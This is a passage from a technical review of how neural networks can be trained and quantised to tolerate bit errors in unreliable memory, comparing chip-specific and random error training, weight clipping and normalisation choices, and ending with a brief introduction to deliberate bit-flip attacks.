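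The harm a recovering cell does should also depend on the training rule. In *MATIC*, each update starts from the value that the faulty memory returns. In the last example, the stored weight would therefore move from 2 to 6, to match the faulty cell, and would still read 6 after the cell recovered. Stutz and colleagues describe a different rule for training with random errors, which applies each update to the undisturbed copy of the weights, so the stored value and the value read can remain different. If their fixed-pattern training works the same way, part of the damage in their tables may come from this update rule rather than from chip-specific training itself. Neither group compared the two rules, although doing so would take fairly little work.

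The example also suggests another reason to raise the error rate in steps. Stutz and colleagues argue that the steps are essential when training on a fixed pattern, because they expose the network to the lower error rates as well. Koppula and colleagues introduced them to stop training from failing. The steps may not solve the problem of recovering cells, since nothing in the later steps keeps the network accurate at the earlier rates. Mixing several rates throughout training would be a more direct solution.

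### Preparing a network for every chip

One practical response is to accept that the protection doesn't transfer and retrain the network for each chip separately, but this can take a long time. *eFAT* (Hanif and Shafique, 2023) reports that a single pass of retraining on one RTX 3080 graphics processor takes about 14 seconds for VGG11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and about 150 minutes for the larger VGG16 on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection. One pass for each of 1,000 chips would therefore take about four hours for VGG11 and 104 days for VGG16. The developer also has to repeat the work for each new version of the network.

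An option that takes less computation is to leave the training alone and change only the rounding. *FAQ* (Hanif and Shafique, 2023) does this for stuck cells in on-chip weight memory, storing each weight as the nearest value that its memory location can still hold. Each of a weight's eight bits can be healthy, stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. A table lists the best replacement for all 256 values under every combination, so the program only has to look each weight up.

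For example, if the bit worth 64 is stuck at 1, a weight of 23 stored in the usual way reads as 87, an error of 64. The closest value to 23 that already has a 1 in that bit is −1, which is 11111111 in two's complement. Storing −1 instead reduces the error to 24.

With 1% of cells stuck, ResNet-18 lost 15.8 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 without this method and 0.65 points with it. With 4% stuck, it lost 79.5 points without the method and 3.15 with it. About half of stuck cells already hold the correct bit, so 4% of stuck cells means roughly 2% of bit errors. Changing the weights took less than 5% of the time needed for one retraining pass.

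The method also helps when retraining is still necessary. With 10% of cells stuck, retraining alone recovered 4.36 points of accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the task, while retraining combined with the new rounding recovered 66.97 points.

These results come from simulated faults scattered at random, and the method needs a complete fault map for every chip. But it should avoid the problem of stuck cells that later recover, because each stored value already matches its stuck cells and reads the same whether or not they recover. On a different chip, the altered weights would have no special protection.

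*eFAT* reduces the amount of retraining. Its experiments place faults in the computing array, the grid of units that multiply and add, and leave the stored weights intact. Hanif and Shafique first measure how much retraining a network needs at various fault rates to reach a required accuracy. They then retrain the network for each chip only as much as that chip's fault rate requires, which may be not at all.

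They also merge the fault maps of several chips and retrain once for the whole group. If chips A and B have fault rates P_A and P_B, and a share P_both of the units is faulty on both, the merged map has the fault rate

P_merged = P_A + P_B − P_both.

For two unrelated chips with 5% faults each, P_both is 0.25% and the merged rate is 9.75%. Merging saves work only if one retraining at 9.75% takes less computation than two at 5%. Hanif and Shafique found that the amount of retraining usually rises exponentially with the fault rate, so merging unrelated chips can easily require more computation than retraining for each separately. If 5% faults need two passes and the number doubles with every three additional percentage points, two separate retrainings take four passes, while the merged one takes about six. If the chips shared half their faults, the merged rate would be 7.5% and the merged retraining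 would take about three and a half passes.

Grouping therefore helps mainly when chips have faults in common. Weak cells caused by random manufacturing variation seem unlikely to be shared. Those caused by the memory's layout, such as cells on bitlines far from the selecting circuit, are more likely to be, because every chip of the same design has the same layout.

Merging also relies on a form of transfer. A network trained on the merged map of two chips runs on each chip with only a subset of the errors it trained on, and the fixed-pattern networks did worse in this situation. This is probably not a problem in the computing array. The hardware in *eFAT* can bypass a faulty unit, which has the same effect as setting its weights to zero, and a healthy unit that receives a weight of zero gives the same result. In weight memory, the merged network would need stored values that match the stuck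 cells of every chip in the group, which is impossible if a bit is stuck at 0 on one chip and at 1 on another.

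## Does training on random errors protect real chips?

A network trained on one chip's errors can come to depend on them. Stutz and colleagues tried to prevent this with random bit error training (RandBET), which draws new random errors at every training step. The network never trains on the same fault pattern twice, and nobody has to measure a chip beforehand. However, RandBET's errors are spread uniformly and those of real chips often aren't, so the method has to work on errors in new locations and sometimes in a new arrangement.

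### Training on fresh errors

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Clip every weight to the range from −w_max to w_max.
2. Quantise the weights to the integers that the memory would hold.
3. Run a batch of training images through the network with these integers intact, and work out how each weight should change to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are.
4. Flip each stored bit with probability p, using newly drawn random numbers. Run the same images again and work out a second set of changes.
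5. Add the two sets together and apply them to the unrounded weights, which never contain any errors.

With p = 1%, the fourth step flips about 440,000 of the 44 million weight bits in the main CIFAR-10 network. In mathematical terms, the training looks for the weights w that minimise

average of [ L(f(x; w̃), y) + L(f(x; w_q), y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f is the network and L is the loss. The quantised weights without errors are w_q, and w̃ are the same weights after random flips at rate p. The average is over both the training images and the random draws of the flips.

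The second term of the sum keeps accuracy on intact memory from falling, and Stutz and colleagues found that it also makes training more stable. It should also help prevent the dependence on errors described earlier. In the example of a cell that always flips the top bit of a weight, the network learned to store 5 in order to read 13. When errors are random at a rate of 1%, that bit is wrong in one disturbed pass in a hundred and in none of the clean passes, so a stored 5 would almost always be read as 5.

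Injecting errors from the start of training can stop the network from learning. On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues therefore wait to inject errors until the loss on intact weights falls below 1.75. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, so by then it has learned something but is still far from accurate. They also tried raising the error rate gradually, as Koppula and colleagues do when retraining for DRAM, but this increased robust test error at p = 1% from 7.60% to at least 7.98%.

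The additional pass roughly doubles the computation in training. In practice, training took about three times as long, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to their unoptimised code for injecting errors. The pass adds no time or energy to running the finished network.

### Transfer to other error rates

The table shows robust test error on CIFAR-10 with eight-bit weights, averaged over 50 random error patterns not used in training. Each column is for a different share of wrong bits during testing.

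| Clipping limit | Error rate in training | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% | 85.28% | 89.01% |
| 1 | 1% | 7.38% | 11.10% | 14.90% | 21.08% | 41.11% | 71.09% |
| 0.1 | None | 4.82% | 6.95% | 8.93% | 12.22% | 17.80% | 27.02% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 4.90% | 6.36% | 7.41% | 8.65% | 12.25% | 27.21% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 5.71% | 7.00% | 7.83% | 8.69% | 9.70% | 10.91% |
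| 0.05 | None | 5.44% | 6.53% | 7.18% | 7.92% | 8.70% | 9.56% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 5.24% | 6.18% | 6.73% | 7.26% | 7.88% | 8.49% |

The network trained with a clipping limit of 0.1 and random errors at a rate of 1% does better than clipping alone at error rates of 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, and the gap widens as the rate rises. Its results also vary less between error patterns, with a standard deviation of 0.37 percentage points at the 1.5% rate, compared with 1.29 for clipping alone. Lowering the error rate always lowers its test error, so an engineer can safely raise the voltage, which was not true of fixed-pattern training.

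How far the protection extends to higher rates depends on both the training rate and the clipping. At 2.5%, this network, trained at 1%, no longer does better than clipping alone. Training at 2% keeps the error at that rate down to 10.91%, but raises the error on intact memory by 0.8 points. With the tighter clipping limit of 0.05, a network trained at 1% still outperforms clipping alone by about one point at 2.5%.

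Clipping provides most of the protection. At every test error rate from 1% upwards, networks with a clipping limit of 0.05 and no error training misclassified fewer images than networks with a limit of 0.1 trained at a 1% error rate. Training on random errors helps much less without tight clipping, as the row with a limit of 1 shows. With this loose limit, training at low error rates even did harm. When 1% of bits were wrong, networks trained at 0.01% and 0.1% misclassified 66.07% and 41.10% of images, compared with 32.05% for the network with neither defence. Stutz and colleagues observed that error training by itself tends to widen the range of the weights, and with a wider range, each bit flip changes a weight by more.

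These averages do not seem to depend on which 50 patterns were chosen. Stutz and colleagues took a network with a clipping limit of 0.05, trained at a bit error rate of 2%, and retested it on a million patterns at a rate of 1%. Its robust test error was 6.73%, against 6.71% on the original 50. With 2.5% of bits wrong, knowing the pattern in advance lowers the error by only about 0.6 percentage points. Their best randomly trained network with a single clipping limit had an error of 8.02%, while the clipped fixed-pattern network had 7.41% on the pattern it was trained on.

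The benefit of random training over clipping varies with the network and the task:

- With four-bit weights on CIFAR-10, it lowered the error at a rate of 1.5% from 15.79% to 9.77%.
- With ResNet-50, a classifier with about four times as many weights as the main network, it lowered the error at the same rate from 36.39% to 11.27%.
- On handwritten digits with two-bit weights and 12.5% of bits wrong, the randomly trained network misread 0.9% of images, while clipping alone did no better than guessing.
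- On CIFAR-100, an error rate of only 0.1% raised test error by more than three points even with random training.
- On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, training at 1% raised the error on intact memory from 37.42% to 42.30%, and Stutz and colleagues had difficulty finding a single setting that beat clipping at several error rates.

The last two results suggest that the method is less effective on harder tasks, although it was tested less extensively on them than on CIFAR-10.

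### Transfer to measured chips

Stutz and colleagues then tested the networks on errors measured in real SRAM chips, including the two described earlier and a third. Here they used all the measured errors, not only the persistent ones, and averaged the results over different placements of the weights in memory. None of the networks had trained on these error patterns.

Some of the networks had a single clipping limit of 0.05 for all weights. Others had per-layer clipping, which bases each layer's limit on the range of that layer's weights in a network without clipping. Networks marked "Random" in the table also trained on random errors, at 1.5% with the single limit and 2% with the per-layer limits.

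| Chip and share of wrong bits | No defence | Single limit | Single limit, random | Per-layer limits | Per-layer limits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1, 0.86% | 23.57% | 7.17% | 7.04% | 6.52% | 6.14% |
| Chip 1, 2.75% | 89.84% | 10.50% | 9.37% | 8.48% | 7.58% |
| Chip 2, 0.14% | 6.00% | 5.98% | 6.00% | 5.64% | 5.34% |
| Chip 2, 1.08% | 74.00% | 10.02% | 9.00% | 8.97% | 7.34% |
| Chip 3, 0.03% | 5.47% | 5.78% | 5.85% | 5.52% | 5.19% |
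| Chip 3, 0.5% | 80.49% | 11.88% | 12.44% | 16.14% | 8.63% |

Every network trained on random errors stays useful on real chips where an undefended one fails. But with the single limit, clipping again provides nearly all of the protection. Random training reduces the network's error by about one more point on chips 1 and 2 at the higher memory error rates, makes almost no difference at the lower ones, and is slightly worse on chip 3.

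The arrangement of the bit errors matters. On chip 2, where they line up along columns, the network with a single limit and random training has an error of 9.00% when 1.08% of bits are wrong. On chip 1, where they are scattered, its error is about the same when 2.75% of bits are wrong. The per-layer networks show the same pattern, with errors of 7.34% on chip 2 and 7.58% on chip 1.

Simulated uniform errors closely predict the same single-limit network's results on chip 1 but underestimate the damage on chips 2 and 3. In the simulation, the network has an error of 5.62% on intact memory, 7.02% with 1% of bits wrong at random and 8.51% with 2.5% wrong. On chip 2, the simulation predicts an increase of about 1.4 points over intact memory, but the actual increase is 3.4. On chip 3, the network's error rises by 6.8 points at the chip's higher bit error rate, whereas random errors in 0.5% of bits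 would raise it by 0.9.

Chip 3's exact error rates are uncertain, because Stutz and colleagues list them as 0.03% and 0.5% in their results but as 0.597% and 2.297% in their summary of the measurements. Even at a rate of 2.3%, random errors would do less damage to this network than chip 3's errors did.

Someone who chose between the two kinds of clipping by simulation alone would also pick the wrong one for chip 3. On random errors at a rate of 1%, per-layer clipping gives an error of 6.53% and the single limit 7.18%, but on chip 3 per-layer clipping is more than four points worse than the single limit. Adding random training to the per-layer limits nearly halves the error on chip 3, from 16.14% to 8.63%, by far the largest benefit of random training in the table.

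These results come from three chips and a handful of networks, and Stutz and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between placements, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The per-layer network's good result on chip 3 also depends on its settings. With looser per-layer limits of 0.25 and training at 1%, its error there was 11.94%. Overall, the results suggest that training on uniform errors transfers well to chips with scattered errors, and less predictably to chips with weak columns.

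### Errors outside the weights

Stutz and colleagues also tested errors in the input image and the activations, both stored as eight-bit integers. They introduced errors into the image once, before the network processed it, and new errors into the activations after each of the network's 13 blocks of layers.

All the networks in this table have per-layer clipping. The last three columns each expose only one kind of data to errors.

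| Errors during training | No errors | 1% of weight bits | 0.5% of input bits | 0.5% of activation bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.96% | 7.04% | 22.80% | 21.58% |
| Weights (1%) | 4.62% | 6.36% | 22.40% | 19.83% |
| Activations (0.5%) | 5.43% | 7.96% | 21.90% | 10.16% |
| Weights (1%), inputs (0.1%) | 5.50% | 7.49% | 9.10% | 25.83% |
| Weights (1%), inputs (0.1%), activations (0.1%) | 9.16% | 11.09% | 13.80% | 13.51% |

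Training on weight errors barely helps against input errors. At this setting, it helps a little against activation errors, but not reliably. A network trained with 0.1% of weight bits wrong had 24.94% error when tested on activation errors, which was worse than clipping alone. With tighter clipping, training with 1% of weight bits wrong raised the error from 27.36% to 35.79%.

Protection does not transfer in the opposite direction either. The network trained on activation errors handles those much better, but it does worse on weight errors than a network with clipping alone. Training on errors in both weights and inputs more than halves the damage from input errors but increases the damage from activation errors. In these experiments, training reliably improved tolerance only to errors in the kinds of data it disturbed.

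One likely reason is that a weight error alters the calculation in the same way for every image, whereas an input error changes the image itself. If 0.5% of an image's bits are wrong, about 4% of its colour values are affected. A network with enough spare weights to tolerate losing some can still easily make mistakes on a speckled image.

Training with errors in weights, activations and inputs protects all three to some extent, but it raises the error rate on intact memory to 9.16%, from 4.62% with training on weight errors only. The network also handles weight errors worse than if it had never trained on them. Most of the increase on intact memory comes from combining weight and activation errors, which raises the error rate to about 7.6% even without input errors.

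Mixing the three kinds of error at lower rates might avoid much of this loss of accuracy. When all three rates were 0.1% during training, the error on intact memory was only 5.16% and the error with 0.5% of input bits wrong was 12.20%, both measured on 1,000 images. Stutz and colleagues give no result for activation errors with this network, so its higher accuracy may have come with weaker protection against them. They also mention keeping the three kinds of data in separate memories at different voltages, but say this may be undesirable for chip design.

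### A conflicting result from DRAM

These results are hard to reconcile with Koppula and colleagues' conclusion, from the retraining test described earlier, that a well-fitting error model is critical. They also argued that injecting bit errors is not regularisation (a change to training that makes a network generalise better), because it did not improve accuracy on reliable memory.

The two groups mostly agree about reliable memory. In the tests by Stutz and colleagues, adding random memory errors at 1% during training to a clipping limit of 0.1 did not improve classification error on reliable memory, which went from 4.82% to 4.90%. But this is little evidence about transfer between fault patterns, because a network can cope better with new memory errors without classifying new images any better, as this one did. The experiment with the poorly matched model is stronger evidence for the conclusion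 of Koppula and colleagues, and there are several possible reasons why its result was different.

The simplest explanation is that the two experiments may have tested transfer in opposite directions. Stutz and colleagues trained on uniform errors and tested on structured ones. Uniform errors were the best fit for the three DRAM modules on which Koppula and colleagues checked their models. If the poorly matched error model was one that concentrates errors in rows or columns, Koppula and colleagues' experiment shows that training on structured errors doesn't protect against uniform ones, and both results could be right.

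The lack of weight clipping is another strong candidate explanation. Koppula and colleagues replaced implausibly large values with zero, but they did not keep the weights within a small range during training. In the CIFAR-10 tests, training on random errors protected the network much less with a loose clipping limit of 1 than with a tight one. But it still cut the network's error by more than half at a bit error rate of 1%, so a lack of clipping would explain a smaller benefit better than it would explain almost no benefit.

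The number format could matter if the DRAM experiment used floating-point weights. Koppula and colleagues tested 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which a flipped exponent bit can do enormous damage, as well as 4-, 8- and 16-bit integers. The format is a less convincing explanation for the integers, which Koppula and colleagues quantised symmetrically, with the range of values centred on zero. When Stutz and colleagues also used symmetric quantisation, random training still lowered the error from 9.44% to 7.70% at a fault rate of 1%.

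Data layout probably plays some part, since the top bits of many values shared a bitline in Koppula and colleagues' setup. Uniform errors at 1% almost never hit even ten particular bits at once, so training on them rarely exposes the network to anything like a weak bitline. But the column-aligned SRAM chips pose a similar problem, and networks trained on random errors got worse on them without failing completely.

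Another difference is that the DRAM experiments put errors in both the weights and the inputs of each layer, while the tests on measured SRAM put them only in the weights. Koppula and colleagues found that weights usually tolerate more errors than layer inputs do, so the SRAM tests may have been easier. This difference cannot by itself explain why one error model worked and the other did not if both disturbed the same data, but it could make a poor match between the error model and the chip more harmful.

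The amount of training also differed. Koppula and colleagues retrained an existing network for 10 to 15 passes through the data. Stutz and colleagues trained theirs from the start for 250 passes on CIFAR-10, and every training step included a run without errors. So few passes in the first case may be enough for a network to adjust to one kind of error but not to tolerate errors in general.

The gains from chip-specific and random training differ less than they first appear to. With well-matched retraining on DRAM errors, the error rate at which accuracy falls to 89% rose more than tenfold. By the same measure, the undefended CIFAR-10 network of Stutz and colleagues tolerates just under 0.5% random errors, and their network with a clipping limit of 0.05 and training at 1% random errors tolerates more than 2.5%, at least a fivefold gain without any knowledge of the chip. However, clipping alone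 also exceeds 2.5%, so this comparison supports the method as a whole rather than random training in particular.

Stutz and colleagues compared their method with fixed-pattern training on SRAM errors, not with the DRAM retraining, so their results can't show which explanation is right. To test this directly, researchers could retrain one network four ways, using either uniform errors or a fitted error model, each with and without clipping, and run all four versions on the same DRAM modules.

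## What makes a network tolerate errors it has not seen?

In the experiments so far, clipping gave most of the protection against unfamiliar errors, and it uses no information about where errors occur. Other properties of a network may help in the same way, and the training loss is a good place to look for them.

### How a flip changes the loss

Suppose that memory errors change each weight wᵢ by an amount δᵢ. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss from the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained weights:

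L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + Σ gᵢ δᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i. The Hᵢⱼ form the Hessian matrix, which describes how the slopes change. The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the curvature for weight i, or how sharply the loss rises as that weight moves away from its trained value.

Now average over random flips at rate p. The slope term nearly vanishes, because slopes are close to zero at the end of training and upward and downward flips almost cancel. The terms for pairs of different weights are also tiny, because their errors are independent. That leaves the squared error of each weight, which for eight-bit weights averages 21,845 × Δ² × p, as calculated earlier. So

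expected rise in loss ≈ ½ × 21,845 × p × Σ Δᵢ² Hᵢᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the scale of weight i. With a scale of 0.01 and p = 1%, a weight with curvature 2 adds about 0.02 to the loss on average, and a weight with curvature 20 adds about 0.2.

Training on new random errors at every step lowers the average disturbed loss, which is roughly L(w) plus this sum. If two sets of weights fit the data equally well, training therefore favours the one where the loss is flatter. Every weight appears in the sum, so training favours flatness with respect to all of them.

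A fixed fault pattern is a single displacement δ of the weights w. Training on it lowers the loss L(w + δ) for that δ alone, and the loss can still rise steeply in every other direction. This is consistent with fixed-pattern networks failing on random errors. It is also consistent with their trouble when cells recover, since removing the errors moves the weights by −δ, away from the only point where training lowered the loss.

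The expansion is accurate only for small changes, but a sign-bit flip moves a weight by half its range. The expansion can therefore indicate what should help, but it can't reliably predict how much. The evidence for random training comes from measurements of accuracy, not curvature, so flatness is a plausible but undemonstrated reason for its success.

### Do flatter networks tolerate more errors?

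*SAMSON* (2022) examined how the sharpness of the loss affects robustness on noisy hardware. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly with bit flips in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*. They penalised curvature when training a small digit classifier with 21,840 weights, stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers. They then flipped each bit separately and counted the weights in which one flip could cut accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. The penalty reduced the share of such weights from 48.27% to 38.83%.

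Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each update at an unfavourable point near the current weights, left the share at 48.63%. But SAM also didn't reduce curvature in the same group's measurements on digits, so its failure is weak evidence against flatness. The large share that remained after the curvature penalty is stronger evidence. A flip in the top exponent bit can still change a weight by so much that no loss surface would be flat over that distance.

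When weights are stored as eight-bit integers, their range seems to affect error tolerance more than the shape of the loss does. *LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) estimated the damage from flipping a weight's sign bit by multiplying the slope of the loss for that weight by the size of the change. The slope matters because a single flip has no opposite flip to cancel its effect. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for 19.5% of the estimated damage. Training that penalised curvature left the number of highly sensitive weights almost unchanged.

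One method penalises weights that are unusually large for their layer and, separately, the slopes of the most sensitive weights. Across nine combinations of image classifier and dataset, it cut the number of highly sensitive weights by a factor of 5 to 13 and changed accuracy by no more than 0.5 points. The penalty on large weights accounted for most of the improvement. The penalty on slopes, used alone, made the slopes smaller but did not reduce the damage from bit flips.

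A related line of research concerns analogue hardware, which stores weights as physical quantities such as electrical conductance and so disturbs all of them slightly. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with random noise added to every weight, then tested it with various amounts of noise. The table shows accuracy, so higher is better:

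| Training | Test noise 0.02 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.24% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| Noise 0.05 | 77.65% | 70.43% | 56.55% |
| Noise 0.07 | 76.32% | 70.51% | 59.39% |
| Noise 0.08 | 76.24% | 70.96% | 61.36% |
| SAM, best setting | 79.12% | 66.51% | 53.61% |

At the two higher test levels, training with more noise than the test contains works best. Jacobson and colleagues also derived a bound that allows for this. If the training noise σ_train exceeds the test noise σ_test and both are small, then with high probability

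average loss on new data at σ_test ≤ average loss on training data at σ_train + h(‖w‖² / σ_train²),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and h is an increasing function. More training noise raises the first term on the right but lowers the second, so the lowest bound can lie above the noise level of the test.

They then ran the networks on simulated memory devices whose errors, unlike the training noise, depend on the stored weight. On resistive memory, which has large errors, noise training at 0.05 raised accuracy from 65.61% to 73.96%. On a type of flash memory with much smaller errors, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 79.31% to 78.69%, while SAM raised it to 80.28%. Tolerance to simple noise can therefore transfer to a different error distribution, at least when the errors are large.

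None of these tests involved bit flips, which change a few weights by a lot instead of every weight by a little. The advantage of training with excess errors carries over only partly to bit flips. In the experiments by Stutz and colleagues with a clipping limit of 0.05, a network trained at a bit error rate of 2% had 7.13% error when 1.5% of bits were wrong, against 7.52% for one trained at 1.5%. With a limit of 0.1 and 1% of bits wrong, training at 2% was slightly worse than training at 1%.

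### Details of quantisation

The scale Δ enters the expected rise in loss as a square, so the way a network converts weights into integers should affect its tolerance. Stutz and colleagues changed the conversion one step at a time, without clipping or error training. Here are the test errors on CIFAR-10 with eight-bit weights, where each row from the second onwards keeps the changes in the rows above it:

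| Quantisation | No errors | 0.05% of bits wrong | 0.5% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% |
| A separate range for each layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% |
| Range need not be centred on zero | 4.36% | 6.47% | 40.78% |
| Unsigned instead of signed integers | 4.42% | 6.97% | 17.00% |
| Rounding to the nearest integer | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% |

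All five networks are about equally accurate on intact memory, but at a bit error rate of 0.5%, the last has less than half the error of ordinary per-layer quantisation.

Giving each layer its own range helps because, with a single range, the largest weight in the network sets the scale for every layer. A bit flip in a layer of small weights can then cause a very large change relative to those weights.

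The effect of unsigned integers is harder to explain. When the range is not centred on zero, the sign of the stored integer no longer matches the sign of the weight. Stutz and colleagues believe this makes sign-bit flips more harmful, because a 0-to-1 flip in the sign bit lowers the integer, while one in any other bit raises it.

Simple arithmetic suggests, though, that random flips do nearly the same damage in both formats. The signed integer 100 is stored as 01100100, and flipping its top bit gives −28, a drop of 128. The unsigned version adds 127 before storage, so the memory holds 227, or 11100011. Flipping that top bit gives 99, also a drop of 128. The improvement from 40.78% to 17.00% may therefore have another cause, such as chance differences between the trained networks or the way each version discards fractions. Training several networks with each format would help settle this.

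It is also unclear why rounding to the nearest integer helps so much. The ordinary conversion drops the fraction, so 35.9 becomes 35. With 2.5% of bits wrong, rounding to the nearest integer reduced the average error in the weights by only 2%, which seems too little to explain the fall from 17.00% to 11.28%.

With four-bit weights and a clipping limit of 0.1, the network tolerated bit errors only with rounding. Error on intact memory was 5.29% with rounding and 5.81% without it. When 0.5% of bits were wrong, error was 7.71% with rounding and 90.36% without it. The network without rounding was already no better than chance at a bit error rate of 0.01%, or about 2,200 wrong bits. Stutz and colleagues suggest that networks learn to compensate for crude conversion during training, and that this compensation fails once bits flip. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

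### Why clipping helps

An obvious objection to weight clipping is that halving every weight also halves the scale, so each flip does half as much absolute damage but the same damage relative to the weights. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them, so halving all the weights before such a layer leaves the output unchanged.

The expansion leads to the same conclusion. If multiplying all the weights by c leaves the output unchanged, it multiplies Δ² by c² and the curvature by 1/c², so their product stays the same. Curvature alone is therefore a misleading measure of robustness, because rescaling can change it without changing how well the network tolerates errors.

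Stutz and colleagues confirmed the objection by experiment. They took an unclipped network whose output didn't depend on the overall size of its weights and shrank the weights to the range of a network clipped at 0.25. With 1% of bits wrong, its error was 35.25% before shrinking and 35.28% after. The clipped network's error was 16.09%, so clipping must do more than make the weights smaller.

*Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) describes multiplying each layer's weights by a constant before storage and dividing by it after reading, which also divides any error from the memory. This should help in storage formats where the error from a bit flip doesn't grow with the weights. If quantisation adapts its range to the weights, the range and the error from a flip would grow by the same constant, cancelling the benefit.

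Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit of clipping to its interaction with the training loss. To reach a low loss, a classifier has to give the correct class a much higher score than the others. Clipping limits the size of each weight, so the network has to use many weights to produce that difference.

Suppose a score of 10 is the sum of ten weights. One network uses a weight of 8.2 and nine weights of 0.2, and another uses ten weights of 1. A top-bit flip moves any weight by about the size of the network's largest weight, so it changes the score by about 82% in the first network and 10% in the second. Scaling down all the weights in the first network would reduce the score and the error together, so the error would still be about 82% of the score.

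Clipped networks had fewer weights at zero and more near the limit, as this explanation predicts. Stutz and colleagues also found that these networks tolerated small random noise in every weight better, so their tolerance isn't specific to bit flips. It doesn't depend on training with quantised weights either. When the weights were quantised only after training, a clipping limit of 0.1 still reduced the error from 30.58% to 9.80% at a bit error rate of 1%.

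A further test of the explanation used label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 90% instead of 100%. The network then needs smaller differences between scores, so it has less need to use many weights. With a clipping limit of 0.15 and 1% of bits wrong, label smoothing raised the error from 13.08% to 29.40%, but on intact memory it raised the error only from 4.42% to 4.67%. With a tighter limit of 0.05, the error rose only from 7.18% to 7.30%, perhaps because even 90% confidence then requires many weights.

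The result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because label smoothing also narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the other scores. With a narrower gap, a disturbance of the same size can change the answer more easily, however many weights contribute. A stricter test would compare networks with equal score gaps but different numbers of large weights.

Clipping too tightly increases error. At a limit of 0.025, the network could no longer reach high confidence, and its error on intact memory was 7.10%, compared with 4.32% without clipping. With 1% of bits wrong, its error was 8.18%, a percentage point higher than with a limit of 0.05.

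### Normalisation and limits on activations

The choice of normalisation layer also affects tolerance. Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages stored during training, while group normalisation calculates new averages for every input. With a clipping limit of 0.1 and 1% of bits wrong, Stutz and colleagues measured an error of 18.32% with batch normalisation and 8.93% with group normalisation, even though batch normalisation was slightly more accurate on intact memory.

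Batch normalisation's stored averages may no longer fit once bit errors in the weights have shifted the activations. Recalculating them from the test images, with the bit errors present, cut an unclipped network's test error from 52.52% to 9.63% when 0.5% of bits were wrong. This is strong evidence that outdated averages cause most of the damage. When 0.1% of bits were wrong, recalculating made the test error slightly worse. It also requires a batch of inputs, which a device that handles one image at a time doesn't have. Group normalisation avoids the problem but can reduce accuracy. In ResNet-50, it raised the test error on intact memory from 3.67% to 6.81%.

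Normalisation also features in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022), which examines whether training on one shape of fault protects against others. The study simulated transient computing faults, such as those from radiation, which corrupt the output of a convolution (the main image-processing step in such networks) during one run. The stored weights remain correct, so the results don't directly apply to memory errors that persist from one image to the next.

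They trained ResNet44 on faults that corrupted a block of neighbouring values, then tested it on a random mixture of single-value, line and block faults. The unprotected network lost more than 15 points of accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They made three changes in turn:

1. They replaced the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with ReLU6, which also caps values at 6. This recovered about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100.
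2. They added training on block faults, which brought very little further improvement.
3. They moved ReLU6 in front of the normalisation layer, so that it capped faulty values first. The gain in accuracy under faults then reached about 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100.

Cavagnero and colleagues argue that in the usual order, extreme values from injected faults distort the averages that normalisation collects during training. The problem in the bit-error experiments was different, since the averages were sound and the faults came later, but either problem would make a network worse at handling faults.

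The final network also did well on faults absent from its training. When single bits flipped in the results of processor instructions, it made almost no wrong predictions. When random values replaced the results of a whole group of parallel threads, wrong predictions fell more than tenfold on CIFAR-10 and 3.2-fold on CIFAR-100. Faults still altered the network's output about as often as before, but changed the predicted class much less often.

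It is unclear how much of this tolerance came from training on faults, because the experiments didn't include a network with ReLU6 before normalisation and no fault training. The cap on activations might account for most of the gain. The results also combine three fault shapes, including the block shape used in training, so the improvement on lines and single values could be smaller than the average.

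## Do defences against random errors hold against deliberately chosen ones?

Random errors mostly hit unimportant bits, and their effects partly cancel because some flips raise the loss and others lower it. An attacker can instead choose important bits whose flips all raise the loss. Suppose every flip changes the loss by the same amount a, either up or down. Then n random flips typically change the loss by about √n × a, while n flips that all raise it add n × a. By this estimate, 100 chosen flips do as much damage as 10,000 random ones, and targeting the weights that affect the loss most would do more.

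Stutz and colleagues limit how many bits their attacker can flip, with at most one flip per weight. The attacker knows the weights, the loss gradients and the number format, but can't alter inputs or activations. Broadly, such attacks use the gradients to estimate which bits are most sensitive.

An untargeted attack is meant to cause any kind of error, while a targeted attack steers inputs towards a particular wrong answer and can be hard to notice. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) flipped 27 of the 88 million weight bits in a ResNet-18. The network then labelled every picture of a hen as a goose, but still classified 59.35% of other images correctly.

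Full knowledge of the network is a strong but plausible assumption. Many applications use public models, and Rakin and colleagues cite earlier attacks that recovered a private network's structure and weights from information leaked by the hardware. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) concerns attackers who don't have the weights.

### Random training under attack

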